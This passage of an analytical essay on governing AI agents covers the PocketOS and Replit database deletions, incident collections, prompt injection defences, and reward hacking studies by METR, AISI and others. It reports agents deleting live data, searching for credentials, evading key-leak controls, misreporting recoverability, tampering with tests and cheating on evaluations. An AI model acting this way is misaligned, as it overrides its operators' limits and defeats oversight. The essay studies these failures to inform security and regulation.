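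Crane and Railway disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane says that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, whereas Crane wanted limits by type of operation. A token for the test environment would have saved the database. But if PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live site, a token for the live environment might still have allowed the deletion.

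They agree on the rest. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same command sent through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. Its documentation said that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway kept disaster backups at another site. By 27 April it had recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

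This is strong evidence for the engineers' view. Any one of several well-known controls would have prevented the loss, and the one Railway added works no matter which model sends the command. The Daily WTF, a site where programmers collect examples of bad practice, treated the incident as a case of careless handling of tokens and backups.

None of it explains why the agent went looking for a token. When Crane asked, the agent produced what he calls a confession, according to which it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had broken its rules by acting without permission. The model wrote this afterward, with news of the disaster in its context, so the explanation can be plausible without being accurate. Even if accurate, it explains the wrong guess but not the search for a token. Training may have rewarded finished tasks, so that an obstacle became something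 to get past. Something earlier in the context may have made improvisation look acceptable. Or the model may have continued a common pattern in programmers' scripts, which often load a token from a file. Each explanation calls for a different fix, probably by a different company.

The question matters even to an engineer who has no interest in models. Suppose a company has 50 places where an agent might find more access than it should have, and each has a 1% chance of being open. A component that blunders into one place at random finds it open 1% of the time. A component that tries all 50 finds at least one opening with probability

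$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

The same company, with the same controls, is about forty times more exposed to a component that searches.

Security engineers have always designed for attackers who search for weaknesses, and they have established practices for dealing with employees who misuse legitimate access. On this view, an agent is more like an employee with poor judgement than a failing disk. Mawson reports a case that fits this view, in which an OpenAI agent trying to obtain another team's work published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, splitting it into pieces to evade security controls. Treating agents this way is sound but expensive, and how much to spend depends on how often agents search for ways around a control. The controls don't explain why agents do this, so that frequency, and therefore the right budget, remains uncertain.

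### The earlier deletion at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and the project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," he wrote in a post quoted by The Stack, then asked how anyone could use a tool that ignored all orders.

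In this case the agent didn't need a stray token, because the platform gave it access to both development and live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating the two databases automatically, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". It is fair to say that isolation can guarantee this, unlike an instruction to the agent.

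The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and an outside observer can't tell which. A less stubborn user might have given up without trying the backup. Ordinary practice can address this too, by having the platform show users directly which versions are recoverable so that they don't have to ask the agent. But someone has to realise in advance that the agent may misreport the damage it has caused.

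Replit's repair protected only its own customers. PocketOS, which used other companies' products, lost its database in a similar way the following spring.

### What incident collections can show

Airlines learn from one another's accidents because investigators publish their findings, and several groups now collect agent failures, hoping for a similar effect. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had 30 cases by October 2026, going back to 2022. According to Mawson, they include unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The security company Cyera counted 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 records, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed 695 incidents.

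The totals differ so much partly because they include different things. More than half of the records in the registry are vulnerabilities that researchers reported or demonstrated, and very few of those harmed anyone. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted.

Cyera's figure is harder to interpret. Its researchers began with 7,246 public reports, sorted them with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, of which they single out 188. They describe the 188 in one place as cases of direct harm to an organisation without an outside attacker, and in another as cases that involved live corporate systems. Their three incident categories add up to 218. The examples include robotaxis that froze in traffic and a Sears customer service system whose records sat in a publicly accessible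 database, which is an ordinary misconfiguration. Cyera also sells protection against the problem it is counting. The report is useful for its cases, such as an Amazon coding agent that deleted and recreated part of a live system and caused an outage of about 13 hours, but its total is weak evidence.

Every collection also depends on who chooses to publish. One section of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may reflect the companies' publishing habits more than their agents' behavior. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. Collections also overlap little. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two large public repositories and found 20 in one, 16 in the other, and only six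 in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their simplest formula would give 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents. The formula assumes that each repository samples independently and that every incident is equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds when both repositories rely on the same news stories, and incidents that nobody disclosed can't appear in either.

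Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Its researchers link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. But the figures don't include the number of agents in use, so they don't show whether agents became more dangerous. If companies ran ten times as many agents and reported five times as many accidents, the number of reported accidents per agent would have halved.

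Comparisons within a collection can mislead in the same way. In the registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involved harm, against 8% for assistants. This doesn't prove that autonomy is dangerous, because the assistant records come mostly from researchers reporting vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them, while most of the autonomous ones describe events in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the share of records involving harm ranged only from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42%.

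The coding of causes is even weaker, as the PocketOS case shows. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. The AI Incident Database entry emphasizes the token's broad permissions, so a reader searching for model errors would find a different entry from one searching for access control. Halamish and Tokarev classify the incident as a deletion and, a month after Railway recovered the data, still describe some of it as permanently lost. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to assign causes and labels about half of all reported AI incidents as intentional. For a case like PocketOS, that label would depend on whether it referred to Crane's intent or the agent's.

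For the engineers' argument, the most important gap in the data is information about the controls themselves. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry, the sources contain no information about what happened to any safeguard. Companies seldom report a safeguard that worked, so these collections would miss a confirmation step that stopped a thousand bad deletions but might all include one that failed. We therefore can't use them to measure how well least privilege works. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that better coding of the records alone wouldn't help, because public reports leave out material that an investigator needs to find the cause, such as the agent's written reasoning, which companies may consider sensitive.

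Collections of incidents can still prove that a type of failure occurs. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures with no attacker involved, 87 of which did real harm. They also found that an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security test for agents. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database while trying to be helpful. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents, but others can check the InjecAgent finding by repeating the count.

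### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the hardest case for ordinary practice, though at first it looked like a problem that such practice could handle. It resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms that programmers eventually learned to prevent. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the comparison is dangerous because people who believe it will wait for a similar fix.

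Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data. The harness can put markers around an email to label it as data, and developers can train the model to give less weight to instructions inside the markers. But the markers and the email still reach the model as one sequence of text, so training makes the model less likely to follow the email's instructions but can't rule it out.

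David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he thinks they can only limit what a model is able to do. He advises them to assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool it has. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between two programmers that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has just opened a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

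Filters are a poor substitute. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" achieves little because an attacker can keep rephrasing it. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their attacks to each one. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attacker success rates close to zero.

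Models have become more resistant to attack. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong attacks assembled by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, at least one of ten attempts about a third of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 5% chance, at least one of a hundred would almost certainly succeed, so some of the situations tested must have been much harder to attack than others. Those results are a year old, and newer models may well do better. But emails cost almost nothing to send, so even if only one in a thousand worked, an attacker could send a thousand, or one to each of a thousand companies.

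A more promising reply is to rebuild the missing boundary outside the model, as Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich did in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. In the invoice example, one model would receive only the bookkeeper's request and write a short program to open each invoice, extract the amount and account number, compare them with the order, and pay. A second model, with no tools, would read the invoices and fill in the values. Ordinary code would run the program and track where each value came from, so it could block payments to an account number that appeared only in an email. Hidden text in an invoice might still corrupt a value, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

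CaMeL's protections make an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in force, against 84% for an unprotected system. The design also doesn't detect false amounts, so a supplier can still send an inflated invoice, as suppliers could when clerks paid the bills. And the more completely the first model fixes the steps in advance, the closer the system comes to a workflow. The same separation would probably have protected PocketOS, because the agent couldn't have decided halfway through its task to delete a volume. But it would also have made the agent much worse at fixing software, where the next step usually depends on the last error message.

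Ordinary security practice catches much of the prompt injection problem. Engineers know to look for it because a widely used industry list ranks it as the leading risk for applications built on language models. They can often detect it because attackers usually need several attempts and failed tool calls show up in the logs. The cause is harder to correct because it lies in how the model reads. SQL injection remained common for more than a decade after its discovery even though a complete fix existed, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he advises that the job may not be suitable for a language model.

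## The case for rules written for agents

A company can't tell whether a language model suits a job unless somebody finds out how the model behaves in that job. People who want rules written for agents argue that older frameworks don't require anyone to find out. Nobody has to look for, measure or report anything that a framework's description of a system leaves out.

Suppose the company with the unpaid invoices uses a standard form to approve new software. The form covers the supplier, version number, stored data and people with access. A careful manager could fill it in truthfully for an invoice agent without learning what the agent does when a payment fails. Engineers could find out by making a hundred payments fail on a copy of the accounts and counting how often the agent tries someone else's credential. But the form doesn't require this test, and a busy company probably won't run it.

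An article in the legal magazine Solicitors Journal argues that such approvals focus too much on the model, when the risk comes from the whole system, including the model's instructions, memory, tools and credentials. A change to any of these can change the risk while the model stays the same. If the bookkeeper connects the agent to a second bank account on Tuesday, Monday's approval no longer describes what it can do. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A quarterly review might confirm that the agent may add suppliers, approve invoices and make payments, but miss that it can now invent a supplier and pay it. Accountants have long divided those tasks between people to prevent fraud. A business could apply the same division to agents, but someone has to notice that a single agent holds all the permissions.

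Companies that monitor their agents closely may be worse off legally than those that don't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that rigorous monitoring produces evidence that a company knew of a problem, whereas a company that does little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance. A duty to monitor would remove the careless company's advantage, but like other record-keeping duties, it needn't be specific to agents.

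### Principals and agents

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the law professor Noam Kolt, applies older economic and legal work on delegation to AI. Economists study what goes wrong when the person who hands over a task (the principal) and the person who carries it out (the agent) have different information or different aims. The law of agency covers brokers, company directors and others who act on someone's behalf.

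Hidden information is the most familiar difficulty. A job candidate knows their own weaknesses better than the employer does, and the employer may struggle to judge the quality of the finished work. Similarly, the bookkeeper can see that the invoice queue is empty but not whether the AI agent checked each invoice. Agency law requires human agents to tell their principals important facts. Kolt doubts that this duty can apply directly to an AI agent, because researchers don't yet know how to establish what a model "knows".

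Discretion makes this worse. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't say what to sell, to whom, or how to advertise it. A human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Human agents also owe their principals loyalty, and an AI agent can be disloyal without being selfish, for instance by using a customer's confidential information to train a new model. Kolt raises the option of presuming an agent disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. That would do little to protect against deception, since an agent that files false reports can also give false explanations.

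Employers usually manage these problems with pay, supervision and punishment. A large enough penalty can deter even a clerk who is rarely caught, just as higher damages can make up for harm that goes unnoticed. But it doesn't deter an agent that doesn't value money. Developers could try to make the agent care about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who replies that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

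An agent's closest equivalent to pay is its training score, which the model's developer sets long before the bookkeeper delegates anything. The person who bears the loss therefore has no control over the incentive. This seems to be the best reason in Kolt's analysis for giving developers duties of their own.

It is less clear that AI agents weaken supervision. A person can't check thousands of quick actions without losing the benefit of delegating them, and another AI agent used to check them may have the same faults. But Kolt notes that agents can record their activities automatically and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with staff. A researcher can, for example, put an agent through the same situation a thousand times. The obstacle is often lack of access, since outsiders know little about how the leading companies design and test their models.

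Kolt therefore favours identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, continuous tracking, logs, and more access for outside auditors. *Towards Agentic AI Governance (2026)* objects that such arguments rely heavily on the common law, the judge-made tradition of England and America, and leave out civil, religious and customary law. The objection is fair for the duties of disclosure and loyalty, but weaker against the economic argument, because a bookkeeper in Paris has as much trouble as one in Chicago seeing whether an agent did the checks.

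### Knowledge and control

Chris Reed, who distinguished two meanings of technology neutrality in 2007, and his colleagues start from how regulators assign responsibility. Their new research, which Microsoft funded, separates "goal autonomy", which the user keeps, from "solution autonomy", which the user gives to the agent. The bookkeeper decides that the company should pay its suppliers and leaves the agent to decide how.

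Existing regulation assumes that a regulated firm can foresee the risks of its work and explain its failures, and that people make its decisions. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous agents weaken all three assumptions, partly because knowledge and control are split between companies. For example, a developer may have seen in testing that its model looks for other credentials after an access error. The company that builds the model into accounting software may never hear of this, and the bookkeeper who uses it almost certainly won't. Yet the regulator usually holds the bookkeeper's company responsible. That company also knows things about its suppliers and accounts that the developer doesn't.

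Regulators could require users to obtain the missing information by contract. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms that outsource computing to ensure that the supplier discloses any development that could materially affect its ability to do the work. The government can also place suppliers under direct supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. Disclosure duties are well suited to emergent tool misuse, because the developer is often the first to notice the behaviour, while the user is the first to deploy the agent where that behaviour is dangerous.

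Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent's decisions should be at least as good as those of a person in the same situation. If the agent kept a company's books, a court could hear evidence from accountants about what a competent bookkeeper would have done. This standard is practical and close to what supporters of technology-neutral law want, but it does not account for what happens when many companies use the same model.

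Suppose 1,000 companies each employ a clerk who makes a serious mistake on 1% of days, independently of the others. On any given day, about ten companies are affected. If all 1,000 instead use an agent that makes the same mistake on the same 1% of days, nothing goes wrong for weeks and then every company is affected at once. The average error rate is identical, so by that measure the agent is "as good as a human", but suppliers and banks could absorb the clerks' mistakes much more easily. Reed and colleagues recognise this danger of correlated behaviour and want regulators to monitor systems while they run, almost certainly with supervisory AI. They still consider outcomes, guidance and internal governance the right basic tools, so they argue for adapting existing regulation rather than replacing it.

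### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A more radical proposal would place duties on the agent itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes work, above all in government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk. If the bookkeeper wanted to delay payments by telling suppliers about an invented bank failure, a law-following agent would refuse to send the message, but a henchman might send it.

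*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, traces the proposal's basis to agency law. A human agent always keeps an independent duty to obey the law, which stops a principal from profiting by sending someone else to break it. Software has no such duty, because the law imposes duties on persons. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights, and leave open whether they should ever become legal persons.

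They doubt that lawsuits alone would produce law-following agents, because it is hard to detect harm, prove its cause and collect damages. Lawsuits are weaker still against governments, which have legal immunities. They would therefore require agents for some government uses to reach a minimum score on a test of obedience to law before deployment. They are less certain about private companies, and suggest that developers might at least disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

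This would address some deceptive behaviour, such as lying to suppliers, and some tool misuse, such as breaking into another company's computers. It would do much less about reward hacking, because an agent that clears the queue by marking invoices "under review" may break no law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI (2026)* warns that laws written for people can also miss harms that arise only at an agent's speed or scale. For example, one clerk asking a supplier for a discount does no harm, but ten thousand automated requests a day could overwhelm the supplier's staff.

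A milder version judges the agent as if it were a person. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) suggests as a starting point that no agent should do anything that would be illegal for its user. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* finds this comparison useful but fragile. Future agents might copy themselves, erase their own memories or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did the same had broken the law. The institute adds that the comparison can't support laws that apply only to agents, since no human could violate them. This second point is less persuasive, because a legislature can require operators to ensure that their agents behave in a certain way without giving the agents any duty.

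### What the rules would require

Most of these proposals lead to a short list of practical requirements. The least familiar is a propensity test, which measures what an agent tends to do when it has the chance, rather than what it can do. Gabriel and colleagues describe an AI research assistant that tried to remove a strict time limit by rewriting the code. A capability test would show that the assistant can edit code, which its users want it to do. To measure propensity, testers would give it many tasks with time limits and count how often it tampered with the limits.

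| Requirement | For the invoice agent | Main target | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Every message and payment carries a code that names the responsible company | Harm that victims can't trace | It doesn't prevent the harm |
| Limited, revocable authority | The agent's bank credential expires with the task, as do those of any agents it has recruited | Emergent tool misuse | The agent may find a credential that everyone forgot |
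| Independent action log | A separate system records what the agent read and did | Deceptive behaviour | The log may not reveal why the agent acted |
| Propensity test | Engineers make payments fail and count improper workarounds | Reward hacking and tool misuse | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Duty to obey the law | The agent refuses to send suppliers a false excuse | Deception and misuse that break the law | Much harmful behaviour is legal |

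Security engineers are already familiar with limited credentials and independent logs, so an agent-specific rule requiring them would mainly affect companies that haven't adopted them. Propensity tests are different, because an engineer who treats the model as an unreliable component can build good controls without measuring how it tends to behave. These tests would measure how often an agent looks for a way around a control, a figure that security budgets lack.

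The log has to be independent because an agent's account of itself is weak evidence. The Solicitors Journal points out that an explanation isn't reliable just because it appears in an audit log, particularly if the agent chose what to include. Revoking authority is also harder than it sounds, because an agent may have recruited other agents, and switching off only the first may leave the rest working.

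### Where an agent begins

Because autonomy comes in degrees, a company could try to stay just below any threshold a rule sets. The invoice company, for example, might fix the order of steps in code. The rule would still have partly worked, because that change would remove much of the danger. An agent that can't choose its next step can't decide to search for a password.

A more serious problem is that companies could make cosmetic changes to avoid the rule. If it exempts systems with a human supervisor, a company could assign one person to approve 600 payments an hour, which leaves six seconds for each. The Solicitors Journal says that where intervention is practically impossible, having a human in the loop mostly allocates blame "to the last person shown the screen". An exemption would have to depend on whether the supervisor has enough time, evidence and authority to stop a payment.

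Graded definitions avoid a single threshold that companies can design around. Kolt suggests treating agency as a continuum, with the case for applying agency law growing as the system becomes more autonomous. A regulator could grade duties in the same way. An agent that only reads invoices might need only an ordinary privacy check. One that prepares payments for approval would need a log, and one that pays on its own would also need spending limits and propensity tests. An inspector could assign these grades by checking the agent's credentials to see what it can do and who can stop it, without deciding whether it "really" has goals. Companies could still argue about borderline cases, but staying just below a threshold would exempt them only from the next grade's duties, not from all of them.

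The published definitions need this kind of adjustment. O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can do computer tasks as competently as a human expert. They add in a footnote that a legal definition should probably be less demanding. A threshold of expert competence would exempt an error-prone agent even if it had access to a live database.

### Who answers for the agent

Ferguson's complaint about "rogue" agents echoes an older worry, which Kolt traces to the technology ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in the 1990s about the computer as a scapegoat. Careless use of agency law could make this scapegoating easier. A principal generally isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so PocketOS or Cursor could say that nobody had authorised the deletion. Oliver adds that if liability depends on control, an operator could reduce its liability by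 controlling its agent less.

Describing an agent's behaviour doesn't have this effect by itself. When a dog has a record of biting, calling it aggressive makes the owner's position worse, because the owner had a warning. Similarly, a test report showing that an agent searches for credentials would make it harder for its operator to claim that nobody could have foreseen a resulting loss. Regulators have also rejected autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection regulator dismissed the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate.

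The objection is stronger against giving agents legal duties than against describing them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would have their own obligation to ensure that their agents follow the law. They compare an agent to a knife that could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade. We would still blame the person holding the knife, they argue, but it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract. They also note that an employer is automatically liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, so recognising wrongs by agents could extend liability to more operators.

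These replies show that duties for agents needn't reduce human responsibility, but courts might interpret those duties differently. A statute could settle this by stating that an agent's breach never reduces what its developer or operator owes. A cautious legislature could begin with identifiers, logs and propensity tests, which all work without making agents legal actors. Kolt's approach to liability doesn't require legal status for agents either. It depends on which company could have prevented the harm and which could pay for it, and it can cover carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent.

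### Rules that freeze today's designs

A detailed rule can outlive the technology it describes. A law requiring companies to keep an agent's written reasoning would lose its value if models began to reason in a form that people can't read, which the Institute for Law & AI considers possible. A rule requiring companies to be able to reconstruct every payment independently would still be useful. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act on similar grounds, arguing that its fixed procedures burden some uses needlessly and miss risks that its drafters didn't foresee.

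A law that doesn't mention agents can still become outdated. Britain's Online Safety Act assumes that people put content on a service where others may come across it. When X's users encountered illegal AI-generated images, the regulator, Ofcom, could investigate whether X had dealt with that risk. But according to Reed and colleagues, it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for making such images.

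Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. *Superintelligence and Law (2026)* recalls a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone had a credible way to make them safe, and notes that society has not done so. The paper also calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. That warning is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which rule a legislature should write.

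Reed and colleagues admit that regulators may not know enough to prescribe safeguards for every use of an agent. They expect regulators will have to let companies devise their own, while requiring them to exchange much more information. Dickinson also thinks companies know their systems better than legislators do, but Reed and colleagues would make them share that knowledge. For example, a developer might have to tell the accounting-software company how often its model tries other credentials after an access error. The company could then decide whether to end the task whenever a payment fails.

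## Reward hacking and the idea of a software defect

If an accounting company knows that its agent tries other credentials when a payment fails, it can end the task at that point. Deciding what to write in the fault log may be harder. Engineers usually call something a defect when a program departs from its specification, though lawyers use the word differently. Suppose the agent empties the invoice queue by marking every invoice as settled without paying anyone. If the specification required only an empty queue by Friday, the agent met it, and the log will show a passed test.

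One view of reward hacking is that the specification is defective and someone should write a better one, which ordinary quality control can handle. Another is that training produces systems that look for whatever scores well, so an agent will find the gaps in the corrected specification too. If the second view is right, someone has to examine the agent itself, and reviewing the specification won't lead anyone to do that.

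### What a checker leaves out

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe software development as a loop in which a developer or an agent revises a program *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$$

Here *R* is the written requirements, and *M* is a set of assumptions about the environment the program will run in, such as its machines, its workload and the ways it might fail. *R* only approximates what the responsible people want (their intent, *I*), and *M* only approximates the real world, *W*. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between *R* and *I* the requirement gap, and the difference between *M* and *W* the model gap.

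Their main example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's program handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data. The benchmark generated its values from a predictable sequence, so the program kept the sequence's starting number and recalculated each value when the benchmark asked for it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't stated in the requirements that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and remark that few people would think to. The benchmark's predictable values also didn't represent the arbitrary ones that real users send.

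A mathematical proof wouldn't have helped, because it can only show that the program meets the written requirements, *R*, under the assumptions in *M*. A proof would close a third gap, the evaluation gap, in which the evaluator accepts a program that breaks those requirements. Such errors are common. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, in which 7.8% of the solutions marked correct failed the original developers' own tests.

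People can close all three gaps in small, fixed systems. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one right answer for each, so its requirements can be complete. Even then, the requirements cover only the arithmetic, not other properties such as how hot the chip gets.

This problem predates AI. Economists have long known that a contract can't cover every contingency, and Volkswagen's engineers exploited the difference between an emissions test and normal driving. Krentsel and colleagues argue that agents make it much worse. A human expert asked to speed up a database would probably reject a program that stores nothing, whatever its score, because the expert brings unwritten knowledge to the task. An agent can't be relied on to apply such knowledge. It also tries alternatives far faster than a person could, and each failed test or benchmark score gives it more information about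 what the evaluator rewards. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve this if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

This definition of reward hacking depends on how a fault came about. A timing fault that the tests happen to miss is an ordinary defect. It is reward hacking if an agent caused the fault by removing locks to make the program run faster, and the tests don't include the workload that would expose the problem. The two programs could be identical line for line, so a defect report, which describes the program, would be the same in both cases. But only the second case gives a reason to check the agent's other work for similar trade-offs.

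### How training selects an exploit

The agent that sped up the database was searching for a good program. Training is also a search, but for habits that score well across many tasks.

Suppose a model's honest method earns a reward 40% of the time on some kind of task, and an exploit earns one 95% of the time. At first the model uses the exploit in 1% of its runs. If each round of training reweights the two methods by the reward they earn, the odds of the exploit grow each round by a factor of

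$$\frac{0.95}{0.40} = 2.375$$

The odds start at 1 to 99. After *n* rounds they are 2.375ⁿ/99, which is about 0.76 after five rounds, or a share of 43%. If the exploit does no real work, the results look like this:

| Training round | Runs that use the exploit | Runs that pass the test | Runs that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 43% | 64% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | Under 1% |

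Anyone who watches only the pass rate would think the model is getting much better. Real training algorithms are more complicated than this, but they also reinforce whatever scores above average.

How quickly training spreads the exploit depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. If the honest method worked 90% of the time, the exploit would have little advantage over it and would need about 80 rounds to reach 43%. If the task is impossible, honest runs earn nothing and training rewards only the exploit. The exploit must also already occur occasionally for training to reinforce it, as Soubki and colleagues confirm in a simulation.

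*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies the same process in real models. In its arithmetic game, the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A second score, which the researchers kept out of training, depends on whether the answer solves the original problem. A run that passes the test without solving the original problem is a reward hack, so the researchers could count hacks exactly.

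The researchers first trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They then gave the others about 15,600 worked examples before the same training. The examples came from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers followed common practice and kept every example that passed the test, and about 1.2% of those, or fewer than 200, were hacks. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from almost no hacking to hacking in 96% of runs in the final evaluation. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near zero after seeing the same examples.

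In this experiment, each bad example got into the training data by passing the test that served as the quality check. As hacking spread, the models also got worse at the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B replaced the test's check with one that always passes, while a smaller model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone usually changed the target number to one it could reach.

A mistake in the tests can make a training task impossible to solve correctly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) deliberately made the test cases wrong for 103 coding problems. A correct program then fails, but a model can still score by ending the program before the tests run or by returning the wrong answers that the tests expect.

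### When the specification forbids the exploit

A better specification would have helped in the database example. But since 2025, researchers have also found many hacks that broke written rules the model had been given.

METR published one of the first systematic studies of reward hacking, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, in June 2025. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026), METR varied the instructions for a task and counted how often the model hacked. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed there when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also 70% when METR told the model that Alzheimer's researchers would rely on its work and asked it to take no shortcuts. When METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%.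 Those models are long out of date, and the differences between prompts may be partly chance, but no wording brought the rate below 70%, even though any human contractor would have understood the instructions.

This is a problem for the idea that reward hacking is a gap in the specification. If *R* forbids cheating and the evaluator accepts it anyway, Krentsel and colleagues would call that an evaluation gap, which they treat as separate from reward hacking. They could reply that *M* contained the false assumption that an agent would obey its prompt. Either way, adding the rule to the requirements isn't enough, because someone also has to check that the agent followed it, and it is hard to write a test for "do not cheat".

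The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in much newer ones. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or one that the rules explicitly forbid. In its tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system, but only within set limits. AISI used another language model to check each run's reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI regards the counts as minimums because this monitor may miss cases.

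All five models in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the task, including the one they were running on. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that the details of training matter more. Rogero's review of other tests also finds mixed results, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

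One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The score for that run would have recorded only a failure to find the string, not the attempted break-in. If the model had obtained the string by cheating, the score would have recorded a success. AISI reads the transcripts of its published evaluations for this reason, but most companies wouldn't spend that much time checking an invoice agent.

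When asked afterwards, the models often failed to acknowledge their attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that some of this may be honest misunderstanding. That is plausible when the task tells the model to break into things, but much less so when the model has been told "Please do not cheat".

### What else a model learns when it hacks

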